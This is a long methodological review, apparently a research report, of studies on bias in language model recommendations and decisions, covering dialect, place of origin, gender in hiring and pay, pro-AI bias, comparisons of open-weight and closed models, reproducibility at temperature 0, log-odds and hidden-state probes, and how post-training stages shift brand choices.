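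Llama-3.1-70B chose 5.9 more Indian restaurants when the request mixed Hindi and English than when it was in Southern American English, and 3.8 more when it was in Indian English. The corresponding gaps for Llama-3.1-8B were 2.5 and 2.1. Mistral Small 3.1 chose 3.1 more Indian restaurants for Indian English, while gpt-oss-120b had no significant differences. The gpt-oss result is less certain because Venkateswaran and colleagues counted only answers with exactly 20 names, and gpt-oss appears from their statistics to have produced far fewer of these than Llama did.

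The wording may account for part of the gap. One of the Southern requests was for "down-home restaurants" and another was for somewhere to have supper, and both phrases suggest American food. The experiment also included no version in standard English, so it can't distinguish a model that adds Indian restaurants for Indian speakers from one that adds American restaurants for Southerners.

Some people who write in a mixture of Hindi and English would welcome more Indian restaurants in their recommendations, but none of them asked for Indian food, and a visitor from Delhi might want to try a local diner. A model could list restaurants from several cuisines and ask which one the user prefers.

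### Place of origin

Where a user lives is often relevant to a recommendation, for example when they need a plumber, but where a person comes from is rarely relevant to how well they would do a job. In *Never tell an AI you're from Naples*, Kayser-Bril (2026) looked for prejudice about places in four open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3, a model from Mistral, the French research model Lucie and the Polish government's PLLuM. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, published the article.

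Models tend to refuse a direct question about where people are most intelligent, so Kayser-Bril asked them to compare two cities at a time, and asked about each pair twice. A city gained or lost a point only if both answers agreed. All four models put Stockholm and Vienna at or near the top and Sofia, Marseille and Naples near the bottom. The correlations between the models' results ranged from 0.47 to 0.77. The French and Polish models did not favour their own capitals, Paris and Warsaw.

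Tests with other adjectives make the ranking harder to interpret. When Kayser-Bril asked for the most stupid cities, only Gemma 3 gave a list opposite to its list of intelligent ones. Lucie and PLLuM seemed to put Vienna or Stockholm first for almost any quality, and all four models ranked cities even on a meaningless invented adjective. For Lucie and PLLuM at least, the order may reflect a general tendency to favor certain city names more than an association between those cities and intelligence.

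The test's questions were also about cities, not users. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that models' word associations poorly predicted which brands they recommended, and the same could be true of cities. Kayser-Bril suggests that companies may use such models to rank CVs, but calls the effects difficult to quantify. A swap test could measure them by changing only the home town on a CV.

### Do models favour men or women for a job?

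In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six open-weight models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each advertisement, the model had to invite either Mr. X or Ms. X to an interview. The prompt said only that the two were equally qualified. The technology news site The Register reported on the study in May 2025 in *Open source AI hiring bots favor men* (Claburn, 2025).

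The headline follows the paper's abstract, which says that most of the models tend to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs. The overall choices don't support the first part of that statement. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the woman, first in the original prompt and then with "Mr." and "Ms." in the opposite order:

| Model | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
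|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 1 | 100 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 61 | 80 | 70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73 | 99 | 86 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87 | 99 | 93 |

Three of the six models favoured women in both orders of the titles, and only Qwen and Llama-3.1 favoured men in both. The order decided about 98% of Ministral's choices, which makes it appear to be the most biased against women in the original prompt.

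The evidence on pay is stronger, but it depends on an adjustment. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used the probabilities of the words "Mr." and "Ms." to set a threshold for each model so that it chose women for half the jobs. Five of the six models then gave women the lower-paid jobs. The gap in advertised pay was about 9% for Llama-3.1 and Granite and more than 50% for Ministral, while Llama-3 gave women jobs that paid about 16% more. Without the adjustment, women's jobs paid less in three models, more in two and the same in one. Llama-3.1 also followed occupational stereotypes, choosing the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs.

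Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, found a small preference for women. Twenty models, both closed and open-weight (including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick), chose between a man and a woman based on documents such as application letters or managers' reports. Each pair of documents appeared twice with the genders swapped, so neither document quality nor order could favour one gender overall. The models chose women in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions where being chosen was desirable, such as for a promotion, a loan or a university place. When the models saw names but no explicit gender label, the figure was 54.1%. When being chosen was undesirable, as in a layoff or an eviction, they chose women 48.7% of the time.

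Both studies found that many models favour women when forced to choose, but Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found much larger differences between models and two clear exceptions. The amount of information about the candidates probably explains much of the difference in size. Mr. X and Ms. X differ only in their titles, so even a slight preference can decide every case, just as a familiar brand was chosen in every trial among identical moisturisers. Rozado's documents differed in content, which could also affect the models' choices.

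The studies could differ on the direction of bias because they used different models and tasks. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested models with seven to nine billion parameters on Indian job advertisements, about 2% of which openly asked for a man or a woman. Rozado also tested larger models, and many of the decisions were unrelated to hiring. An earlier test by Rozado, closer in subject to the Indian study, found that nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). That paper suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description.

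The gender gap reverses when models are asked for a salary instead of a choice. When Keita and colleagues had five models estimate pay for one résumé at a time, every model gave the male version a higher average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. This was true whether the prompt told the model to act as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert trained in fairness. But the résumés differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. The men's used words such as "decisive" and the women's words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women.

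A further experiment with 300 résumés and four models separated the two influences. When the descriptions were held constant, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models in the role of ordinary recruiter, but in only one in the role of senior expert. The masculine descriptions raised it in every model and both roles. The three models affected by the name, title and pronouns were the open-weight Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. The exception was the closed GPT-4o-mini, but one closed model is too few for a general comparison.

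These salary results are compatible with the preference for women in Rozado's paired choices, because a model could choose the woman for the job and still suggest paying her less. A researcher could test this by asking one model for both a choice and a salary on the same pairs of résumés, then repeating the test with the names swapped and the order reversed.

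## Choosing models and comparing open-weight with closed ones

The choice of models can affect a study's result as much as the choice of questions, and a comparison of closed with open-weight models needs several of each. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi and colleagues compared the two groups to test whether models recommend AI too readily as something to study, work in or invest in. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, closed models favoured AI much more than open-weight models did. In the revised version, most of that gap has disappeared.

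### Three tests for a bias toward AI

The revised version covers four closed and seven open-weight models. In the first experiment, the models answered open requests for advice, and AI appeared in 75.18% of their lists. That figure measures AI's prominence and doesn't establish bias, since AI may deserve a place in most lists of promising fields. Prompt wording can also raise such a figure. All 100 prompts in the January version asked about the present, using phrases such as "right now", "currently" or "these days", and some asked for software ideas, where AI is an obvious answer.

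The other two experiments compare the models' estimates with official records, starting with salaries. In January, the recorded salaries came from applications that American employers file to hire foreign specialists on H-1B visas. The model read a job's title, occupation, location and industry, and estimated the yearly salary. For each job, the percentage error is

error = 100 × (estimated salary − recorded salary) / recorded salary

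AI jobs differ from other jobs in many ways, so the researchers compared them with similar non-AI jobs. They grouped jobs into blocks with the same occupation code, state, industry code and full-time status, and kept only the blocks that contained both AI and non-AI titles, as labelled by an open-weight model. They then drew 1,000 titles of each kind from 385 blocks, with equal numbers of both kinds in each block. They measured bias as the average error for AI jobs minus the average error for non-AI jobs.

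Suppose an AI job pays $150,000 and the model estimates $180,000, which is 20% too high. Another job in the block pays $120,000 and the model estimates $132,000, which is 10% too high. The difference between the two errors is 10 percentage points. A model that overestimates every salary by the same percentage would score zero, and so would one that correctly estimates higher pay for AI jobs.

In the revised version, the models overestimated AI salaries by 7.52 points more than other salaries. Changing only a job's title to an AI one raised the estimate by 10.17%. The first result is based on real pay, but two jobs in the same block can still differ in seniority or duties. The second compares the same job under two titles, but there is no record of what the retitled job would pay, so part of the rise could be accurate.

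The visa records may also understate what AI workers earn, because they give the offered wage, which usually leaves out bonuses and company shares. The January records were from the 2024 fiscal year, while the researchers questioned the models between November 2025 and January 2026 without specifying a year. If AI pay rose faster than other pay in the meantime, a well-informed model would have appeared biased.

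In the third experiment of the revised version, the models estimated how many degrees or other credentials a college programme awarded in a given year. (The third experiment in the January version was a probe of open-weight models' hidden states, which the next section covers.) The sample contained 304 yearly records of AI programmes and 304 of other computing programmes, from 2022 to 2024. The researchers matched programmes partly on whether they had a record from the previous year and roughly how many credentials they had awarded then.

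The measure here is a ratio. Let R be the predicted number of credentials divided by the recorded number, with an adjustment so that programmes that awarded none can be included. Then

relative overestimation = 100 × (R for AI programmes / R for other programmes − 1)

If models predicted 20% too many credentials for other programmes and 54% too many for AI programmes, the result would be 100 × (1.54 / 1.20 − 1), or about 28%. The study's actual result was 28.47%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.8% to 46.3%. The result rose to 39% when the comparison included only computer science programmes, so an unusual choice of related subjects for comparison does not explain it.

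Part of the overestimation arises because many AI programmes are new, and a new programme awards few degrees while its first students are still enrolled. Among programmes with a record from the previous year, the overestimation was only 14.6%, and the confidence interval barely excluded zero. The overestimation also varied by year, from 54% for 2024 to 18% for 2022 and 8% for 2023, and neither of the earlier figures was statistically significant.

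### How the gap changed between versions

The table compares the two groups of models in both versions. The revised averages for advice and salaries were calculated for this report from each model's results, weighted equally.

| | January, closed | January, open-weight | Revised, closed | Revised, open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 4 | 13 | 4 | 7 |
| Lists that include AI | 88.3% | 75.2% | 77.8% | 73.7% |
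| Extra overestimation of AI salaries, in points | 10.29 | 4.24 | 7.0 | 7.8 |

The closed models' lead in recommending AI shrank from 13 points to 4, and in the salary test the open-weight models moved slightly ahead. That reversal depends on DeepSeek, without which the open-weight salary average drops from 7.8 to 6.0 points, again below the closed average. DeepSeek's own figure must therefore be about 18 or 19 points. Changing only the job title had a similar effect in both groups, 10.54% for open-weight models and 9.54% for closed ones, but the researchers did not test this difference for significance.

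The models, the prompts and the analysis all changed between the two versions, so the smaller gap cannot be attributed to any one of them and does not show that closed models became less biased during 2026.

The January version also exaggerates its finding in one place. Trabelsi and colleagues wrote that closed models recommended AI at 1.7 times the rate of open-weight models, but the ratio in their table is 88.3 to 75.2, or about 1.2.

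The size of the January gap also depended on the topic:

| Topic | Closed | Open-weight | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to study | 99.0% | 96.0% | 3.0 |
| Startup ideas | 100% | 92.6% | 7.4 |
| Where to work | 84.0% | 60.2% | 23.8 |
| What to invest in | 70.0% | 51.9% | 18.1 |

Closed and open-weight models both included AI in nearly every answer about study and startups, so the gap between them could only be small. It averaged about 5 points on those two topics, compared with 21 on work and investment. When inclusion is close to 100%, conditional rank is more informative. In lists of what to study, AI's average position was 1.02 for closed models and 1.51 for open-weight ones, so closed models put it first almost every time.

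The January figures for overall inclusion rates are less precise than their published margins of error suggest. Those margins, 2.9 points for closed models and 2.1 for open-weight ones, would be right for 400 and 1,300 independent answers. The answers were not independent, because they came from only four closed and 13 open-weight models, and the 100 prompts were 20 questions in five wordings each.

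For the salary gap, the researchers treated each job title as a separate observation and found a p-value below 0.001. This is good evidence that these models differed on this kind of job, but it doesn't account for how the choice of models affects the result. Among the closed models, the extra overestimation of AI salaries ranged from 4.87 points for Grok, close to the open-weight average of 4.24, to 13.01 for Claude. The gap would have been much smaller in a panel with two more closed models like Grok.

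A researcher could find out why the gap shrank by giving the old prompts to the new models and the new prompts to the old ones. If the new models showed the large gap on the old prompts, the change in prompts would explain the smaller gap. Researchers can run this test on open-weight models for as long as someone keeps the files, and Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B are already in both versions. Testing the closed models depends on whether the providers still offer GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the others from January.

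### Matching the models

Publishing a model's weights does not change its answers, so any average difference between closed and open-weight models must come from something else that tends to differ between the groups. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that post-training may be responsible, because people who rate a model's answers might reward it for presenting AI as a safe, modern choice. They also mention differences in training data, and note that nobody can check either explanation without records that the providers keep private.

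Release date is a simpler explanation for part of the January gap. The four closed models all came out in 2025, while the open-weight group included Mixtral-8x7B, from December 2023, and Mixtral-8x22B and Yi-1.5, from the first half of 2024. Their training text predates much of the boom in AI investment. Mixtral-8x7B was among the models that recommended AI least often, and it was the only one whose salary estimates did not clearly favour AI jobs. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would remove most of this difference. A researcher could instead check whether newer open-weight models recommend AI more than older ones.

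Size is harder to match, because companies rarely publish how many parameters their closed models have. Researchers can match models by price or general benchmark scores instead. Size matters because small models often behave differently from large ones, as the smallest Qwen model did in the flight experiment by Priyanshu and colleagues. An average over small and large models may therefore not describe either group accurately.

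Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can change the answer. In the January salary test, most models had a limit of 16 tokens, which is enough for a number but not for much reasoning. The two gpt-oss models had 256 because the limit also had to cover their reasoning. Where a model allows it, researchers can run the test with reasoning both on and off. Otherwise, differences between models may reflect how much each one reasoned.

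Web search should be off for every model, or every model should receive the same pages. If models can choose when to search, differences in their answers may come from how often each one does.

Researchers should also record which copy of an open-weight model they tested. In the January study, one Qwen model was a compressed version that stores its parameters less precisely. The study's researchers ran 12 of the open-weight models on their own hardware but reached DeepSeek-V3.2 through an API, so they had no more control over it than over a closed model. Companies that host open-weight models may also run compressed or modified copies, so two hosts can give different results under the same model name.

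Comparing a closed and an open-weight model from the same company removes some of the differences between developers. In the revised credentials test, the relative overestimation was 13% for Google's closed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for its open-weight Gemma 4 31B, the opposite of what the January gap suggested. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so this single pair does not establish a difference. In January, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b recommended AI almost as strongly as the closed models did. Testing several pairs from the same companies would be more useful than testing a long list of unrelated models.

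### Reporting each model and leaving one out

The credentials test illustrates why a study should publish a result for every model. These are the relative overestimates for AI programmes:

| Model | Weights | Overestimation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 92% | 62 to 126 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Open | 74% | 45 to 108 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 55% | 31 to 82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open | 26% | 7 to 47 |
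| Granite 4.1 30B | Open | 23% | 7 to 42 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 22% | 3 to 45 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | 13% | −2 to 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 12% | −3 to 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 10% | −8 to 32 |
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 9% | −4 to 24 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 7% | −5 to 22 |

The average is 31% for both closed and open-weight models, but the closed average falls to 11% without Claude Sonnet 5. Removing Mistral Medium 3.5, the highest of the open-weight models, lowers their average only to 24%. The medians are 12% for closed models and 23% for open-weight ones, so whether open-weight models appear more biased depends on whether a study reports averages or medians.

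Leaving out one model at a time shows which findings depend on a single model. The overall overestimation of 28.47% does not. It stayed between 23.4% and 30.8% whichever model the researchers removed, and it was still 18.8% when they removed both Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Medium 3.5. The result of the comparison between the two groups, however, does depend on a single model.

A rough calculation indicates how large a gap this panel could have detected. The standard deviation of the results is 40.3 points among the four closed models and 24.3 among the seven open-weight ones. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is therefore

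√(40.3² / 4 + 24.3² / 7) ≈ 22 points

With so few models, the gap would have to be about 60 points to be statistically significant. Asking about thousands more college programmes would make each model's figure more precise, but would reduce the gap's standard error only slightly, because it comes mostly from differences between the models.

One could argue that the four closed models are not a sample from a larger group, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI make many of the closed models that people use, and both versions of the study include one from each. If the aim is only to compare these four with the seven open-weight models, variation between models is part of the answer, not a source of error. But the result then applies only to those 11 models and goes out of date when the companies replace them.

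### Models that share data are not independent

The calculation above treats the models as independent, but they often are not. The 13 open-weight models in the January study include three versions of Qwen3 and a fourth model that DeepSeek made by training an older Qwen model on output from DeepSeek's own model. The study also includes two gpt-oss models, two Mixtrals, and two versions of Yi, one of them retrained by other developers. Grouped by the model they started from, the 13 models form only seven families. If Qwen favours AI because of something in its training data, that one cause could affect four of the 13 results.

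Unrelated companies also train on much of the same web text, and sometimes on text written by each other's models. In the credentials test, all 11 models leaned toward AI. If the models were independent and each was equally likely to lean toward or away from AI, the chance that all 11 would lean the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.1%. Shared training data makes such agreement much more likely, so Trabelsi and colleagues report it in their revised version without calculating its significance.

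A simple remedy is to average the models within each family, then compare the families. To get a confidence interval, researchers can resample whole families, just as they resample whole questions. Neither method corrects for web text that all the families were trained on. Adding more models of the same kind won't help with that, but researchers can search a fully open model's training data for the shared text.

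### Comparing models by their developer's country

Researchers can also group models by where their developers are based. *Your LLM Has a Passport* (Betello, Missault and colleagues, FAccT 2026) compares open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China on a shopping task. According to Monaco and colleagues, the models tended to favour brands from their developers' region when ranking products, but stating the user's location could change the rankings.

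All the models were open-weight, so a difference between closed and open-weight models cannot explain the pattern. The effect of location suggests that the models were partly filling in a missing location. A model trained by an American company may treat a shopper who gives no location as living in the United States, where American brands are easier to buy and have repaired. This would also fit the finding by Kamruzzaman and colleagues that three of four models mostly recommended local brands to shoppers who named their home country. If the skew disappears once the prompt states where the user lives, the remedy is to ask the user; otherwise, the model is favouring certain brands for some other reason.

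Models have not shown such a clear home advantage on open questions. Rienecker and colleagues found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 named more American than Asian options on average, and Kayser-Bril found that French and Polish models did not rank Paris and Warsaw especially highly. The task may explain the difference. On an open question, the model has to produce the names itself, and American brands are common in English web text, whoever trains the model. When a shop supplies the list, it already includes less familiar brands, and a preference among them can affect the order.

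The restrictions a developer places on a model's answers, called guardrails, can also complicate the comparison. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, found that DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly. They discuss a conflict between guardrails and bias in the training data. One could push a model toward its home country while the other pushes it away, and the answers would show only the net effect. The result may not apply to shopping, because the questions were about politics, where companies have more reason to add restrictions.

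A study can attribute a difference between models to the developer's country only if it includes several developers from each country. If DeepSeek's model is the only Chinese one, the study can't separate the effect of the country from the effect of the company. The study should also ask every model in the same languages and state in the prompt where the user lives. Brands from each country should be equally available in that place, or a model that recommends what the user can buy will appear to favour one country.

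### When an open-weight result extends to closed models

One open-weight model is enough to show that a language model can have a certain bias. If Llama recommends studying AI to people who would be better off studying something else, at least one model has the bias, and others might. But any claim about closed models needs some evidence from closed models.

Tests on open-weight models are a better guide to the direction of a bias in closed models than to its size. In the credentials test, the seven open-weight models overestimated AI programmes by 31% on average. The estimated bias was also above zero for all four closed models, though clearly so for only one. The closed models also averaged 31%, but none of them came within 17 points of that figure. Monaco and colleagues' measurements of brand familiarity bias show the same pattern, since DeepSeek's bias was in the same direction as the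 closed models' but differed in size.

Even the direction of a bias can differ between open-weight and closed models. Gemma-7B and GPT-4o, for example, had opposite preferences between local and global brands. A group of large, recent open-weight models from different families is a better basis for predicting a closed model's bias than one small model, especially if they all agree. If they disagree, there is no good reason to expect the closed model to match any particular one of them.

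Researchers can test whether an open-weight model is a suitable substitute for a particular closed one by giving both the same questions and comparing their answers question by question. Overall averages are not enough, because two models could each recommend AI in 75% of lists but in response to different questions. For example, one might recommend it to every student and the other to every investor. If the two models' results are correlated across questions, researchers can use the open-weight model for further questions of the same kind and occasionally check its results against the closed one.

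A stricter check is to predict the effect of a change. Suppose removing the words "right now" from the prompts lowers AI's inclusion rate by 20 points in several open-weight models. Researchers could write down that prediction before making the same change with a closed model. A similar drop would be evidence that the wording affects both in the same way. If the closed model's rate stayed at 88%, the explanation would not extend to it. Researchers outside the company cannot inspect a closed model's hidden states, but they can test what an explanation based on open-weight models' hidden states predicts about the closed model's answers.

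Open-weight models are also useful as a fixed point of comparison. A researcher who repeats an audit every few months could include the same downloaded model each time, with the same settings. If its results stay the same while those of a closed model shift, the closed model or its settings have probably changed. If both shift, the cause is more likely to be the questions or the way the researcher counts the answers. Trabelsi and colleagues could make this comparison by rerunning the January prompts on the two open-weight models that appear in both versions of their study.

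All of these comparisons use models run through an API or on the researcher's own computer. A finding that holds for both Llama and GPT-5.6 under those conditions may not hold for someone using ChatGPT, because the app can also give the model web pages, the company's instructions and details from the user's earlier conversations.

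## What open-weight models let researchers see

A saved open-weight model doesn't change, so a critic who suspects that a badly worded prompt produced a result can correct the wording and rerun the test on the same model years later. If a closed model has been retired, the critic has only the answers that the original researchers kept.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

A model sometimes gives different replies to the same question even at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the token with the highest score. According to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B, one of the models in the pro-AI study, and got 80 different replies. The replies matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

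The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a sum can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch. But users don't control which batch their request joins.

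Rounding differences in the scores are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. If Brooks and Nike have nearly the same score, rounding can decide which one the model names, and the rest of the reply then depends on that brand.

This can happen on a researcher's own computer too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B answered one prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical prompts, and in a mixed batch of 128. Four of the five replies were the same, but the one from the batch of 8 differed from the 58th token onward. Because the test used only one prompt, it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

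The number format also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Results were almost perfectly reproducible with 32-bit numbers and least stable with BF16, a common 16-bit format, but 32-bit numbers take up twice as much memory. Another solution is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch. vLLM, the program Trabelsi and colleagues used to run their open-weight models, has a setting for this that works on certain chips (vLLM, *Batch invariance*). In SGLang, a similar program, doing this reduces speed by about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

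Most bias studies don't need identical text from every run. There is no obvious reason why rounding differences would favour one brand over another, so over hundreds of questions they should mainly add a little noise. They are a bigger problem for a swap test that counts changed answers, because some answers would have changed without the swap. Researchers can measure how often this happens by sending the original prompt twice, in different batches.

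To let others repeat a run, a study should record:

- the exact checkpoint, including its revision and number format
- everything the model received, including any system message and the template that the software puts around the question
- the temperature, other sampling settings, random seed and limit on answer length
- whether reasoning was on
- the software version, the type and number of chips, and the batch size

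The raw answers are also worth publishing, because other researchers can count them again even if they can't reproduce them. Trabelsi and colleagues give their prompts, checkpoints and settings in the revised version of their paper and warn that temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output.

### Reading the probability of a choice

Suppose a model must choose between two kettles, A and B. A researcher with the weights can read the probability of each answer directly. If it is 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B, the log-odds in favour of A are

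log(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49

Zero would mean no preference, and a negative number would mean a preference for B. The log-odds are also equal to the difference between the two tokens' scores, divided by the temperature:

log(p_A / p_B) = (z_A − z_B) / T

The other tokens drop out of this formula, so the log-odds describe only the choice between A and B.

Someone who can only collect answers has to estimate the 0.62 by counting. The standard error of a proportion p from n independent answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). To get it down to 0.01, the researcher needs

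n = 0.62 × 0.38 / 0.01² ≈ 2,400 answers

A swap test needs even more answers, because the estimates for both versions of the prompt have sampling error. To estimate the difference between the versions with the same precision, the researcher would need about 4,700 answers to each. A researcher who has the weights needs only one calculation per version.

Log-odds can also reveal an influence that percentages obscure. If a familiar name adds 0.49 to an option's log-odds, the option's probability rises from 50% to 62% when the choice is otherwise even, but only from 95% to 97% when the option is already far ahead. The first increase is six times as large in percentage points, although the name has the same influence on the scores in both cases.

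When a brand name spans several tokens, the first token may not identify the brand. In an answer about running shoes, "New" might begin "New Balance" or "New runners should", so the researcher multiplies the probability of "New" by the probability that "Balance" comes next. If these are 0.10 and 0.90, the probability of "New Balance" is 0.09. If the model might also write the name another way, the researcher adds the probabilities of the versions.

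These probabilities don't always match what the model writes when it answers freely. For example, it may begin with an explanation, which can change its choice. Parikh compared the two measures at several stages of training. At one stage of OLMo 3 7B, the probabilities implied that the model would choose a certain kind of brand 51% of the time, but it did so in 36% of sampled answers. A study that relies on probabilities should therefore check some of them against complete answers.

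Exact probabilities can't make up for having too few questions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding affects the probabilities too, so their last decimal places may differ between computers.

### What the closeness of hidden states can show

A hidden state is the list of numbers inside a model that represents the text it is processing. In the January version of their paper, Trabelsi and colleagues examined the hidden states of 12 open-weight models. They compared the names of academic fields, such as "Artificial Intelligence" and "Chemistry", with positive, neutral and negative general phrases about fields.

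The researchers combined the last layer's numbers for each text into one list, called a vector, and compared vectors by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, and dividing by it means that only their directions count. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The calculation is the same for real hidden states, which have thousands of numbers.

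For each model, Trabelsi and colleagues ranked the fields by their similarity to the phrases. "Artificial Intelligence" ranked highest on average, about six places above the average of the other fields, whether the phrases were positive, neutral or negative. The researchers suggest that AI is central in the models' representations, almost a default example of a field, and that many prompts may therefore lead the models toward AI.

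The result doesn't show that the models prefer AI. If closeness measured preference, AI would be further from negative phrases than from positive ones, and it wasn't. Trabelsi and colleagues say the pattern is hard to explain as the models liking AI. Texts can have similar hidden states because they share a subject or form, and the hidden states for "best" and "worst" may be close because the words appear in similar sentences.

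Another possible explanation is that the length of a field's name accounts for much of the ranking. Earth science was only one to two places behind AI, although it is not a standard career recommendation, and the difference was not statistically significant for the positive and neutral phrases. Computer science and civil, electrical and mechanical engineering were also within three places of AI. All five of these fields have two-word names, like "Artificial Intelligence". Chemistry, biology, mathematics, economics, literature and archaeology, which have one-word names, were all at least six places behind. A researcher could check this explanation by adding "Organic Chemistry" and "Ancient History" to the list, or by replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "AI".

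Even if AI kept its lead in that test, the closeness might have no effect on the model's advice. Researchers could first check whether the models with the strongest closeness also recommend AI most often, since all 12 took part in the recommendation test. To establish a cause, they would have to edit the hidden state and see whether the recommendation changes. The revised version of the paper omits the probe, so its evidence for a pro-AI bias comes from the salary and credentials tests.

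### How often a brand appears in the training text

A hidden state can at most help explain how a finished model reaches an answer. To find out how the model acquired a preference, researchers need its training history, which only a fully open model provides. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of such models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The first stage, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, and two shorter stages followed before post-training.

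A model may favour famous brands simply because their names appear more often in its training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in OLMo 3's training data. They also had the OLMo 3 models judge which of two names was more popular. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between these judgments and the counts was 0.80 on average, and 0.72 for products.

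Those correlations are high partly because of how the researchers chose the names. They took only the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent names of each type, and almost any sensible measure would separate those two groups. Among the 200 most frequent products, the ones a shopper is most likely to hear about, the correlation falls to 0.43.

Mozafari and colleagues also conclude that the models' judgments follow the training data more closely than real-world popularity, which they measured by Wikipedia page views. Their published correlations don't establish this, because they compare the training-data counts with the judgments and with the page views, but not the judgments with the page views. Calling a product popular is also different from recommending it, as Parikh found when models named Nike but recommended Brooks.

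Researchers need an experiment, rather than counts, to separate the effect of frequent mentions from that of other things famous brands have in common, such as better reviews. *Studying how models learn* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes OLMo, describes an experiment in which researchers restarted training from public checkpoints and inserted new facts roughly every 100 steps, without changing the rest of the text. The model's confidence in a fact jumped after each insertion and then faded. Repeating a fact word for word made the model learn it quickly but forget it faster, while paraphrasing it slowed the forgetting.

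A researcher could use the same method for kettles by inserting reviews of an invented brand into the training text, varying their number and how favourable they are, and then asking the model which kettle to buy. If many neutral mentions raised the brand as much as a few enthusiastic reviews did, frequency alone could cause some of the bias.

### Which stage of training changes the recommendation

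Post-training can change a model's preferences again. OLMo 3's post-training has three main stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it is trained on pairs of answers, one labelled better than the other, to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, many of which a program can check, and training rewards the good ones.

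Parikh tracked brand recommendations through these stages in two OLMo models and in Tulu 3 8B, another model with public post-training data. He tested the 26 categories in which models most often name one brand but pick another, usually a more specialised one. Even before post-training, the models were more likely to give the specialised brand when asked for a recommendation than when asked to name a brand. SFT mostly left the picks unchanged, and DPO then moved them 11 to 24 points toward the specialised brand.

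In one check, Parikh had every stage choose from the lists that the SFT stage had written, so the options stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of picks that went to the specialised brand:

| Model | Measure | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Probabilities | 37 | 51 | 50 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Sampled answers | 34 | 36 | 42 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Probabilities | 42 | 51 | 51 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Sampled answers | 38 | 49 | 55 |
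| OLMo 3.1 32B | Probabilities | 45 | 58 | 58 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Sampled answers | 46 | 61 | 61 |

In Tulu and the larger OLMo, both measures rise at DPO. In the smaller OLMo, the probabilities rise at DPO, but the sampled answers barely change until RL. So for two of the three models, there is good evidence that DPO changes what users would see.

The training data don't obviously explain the change. In OLMo 3's preference data, the market leader was the first brand named in only five of the preferred answers to requests for recommendations and five of the rejected ones. The SFT data had more brands and favoured the leaders, which came first in 43 answers, compared with 8 for the specialised brands. Yet SFT didn't make the models pick the leaders more often.

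DPO may instead teach a general taste that then influences which brands the models choose. After DPO, the models also switched from ketchup to pesto when asked to choose a sauce. Parikh suspects that the taste comes from the language models that judge which answer in a pair is better, but regards the exact cause as unknown. There is no clear evidence that OLMo copied the brands of Qwen 3 32B, the model that wrote the preferred answers in half of its pairs. DPO moved the two OLMo models toward Qwen's brands by −4 and +3 points, and neither change was clearly different from zero.

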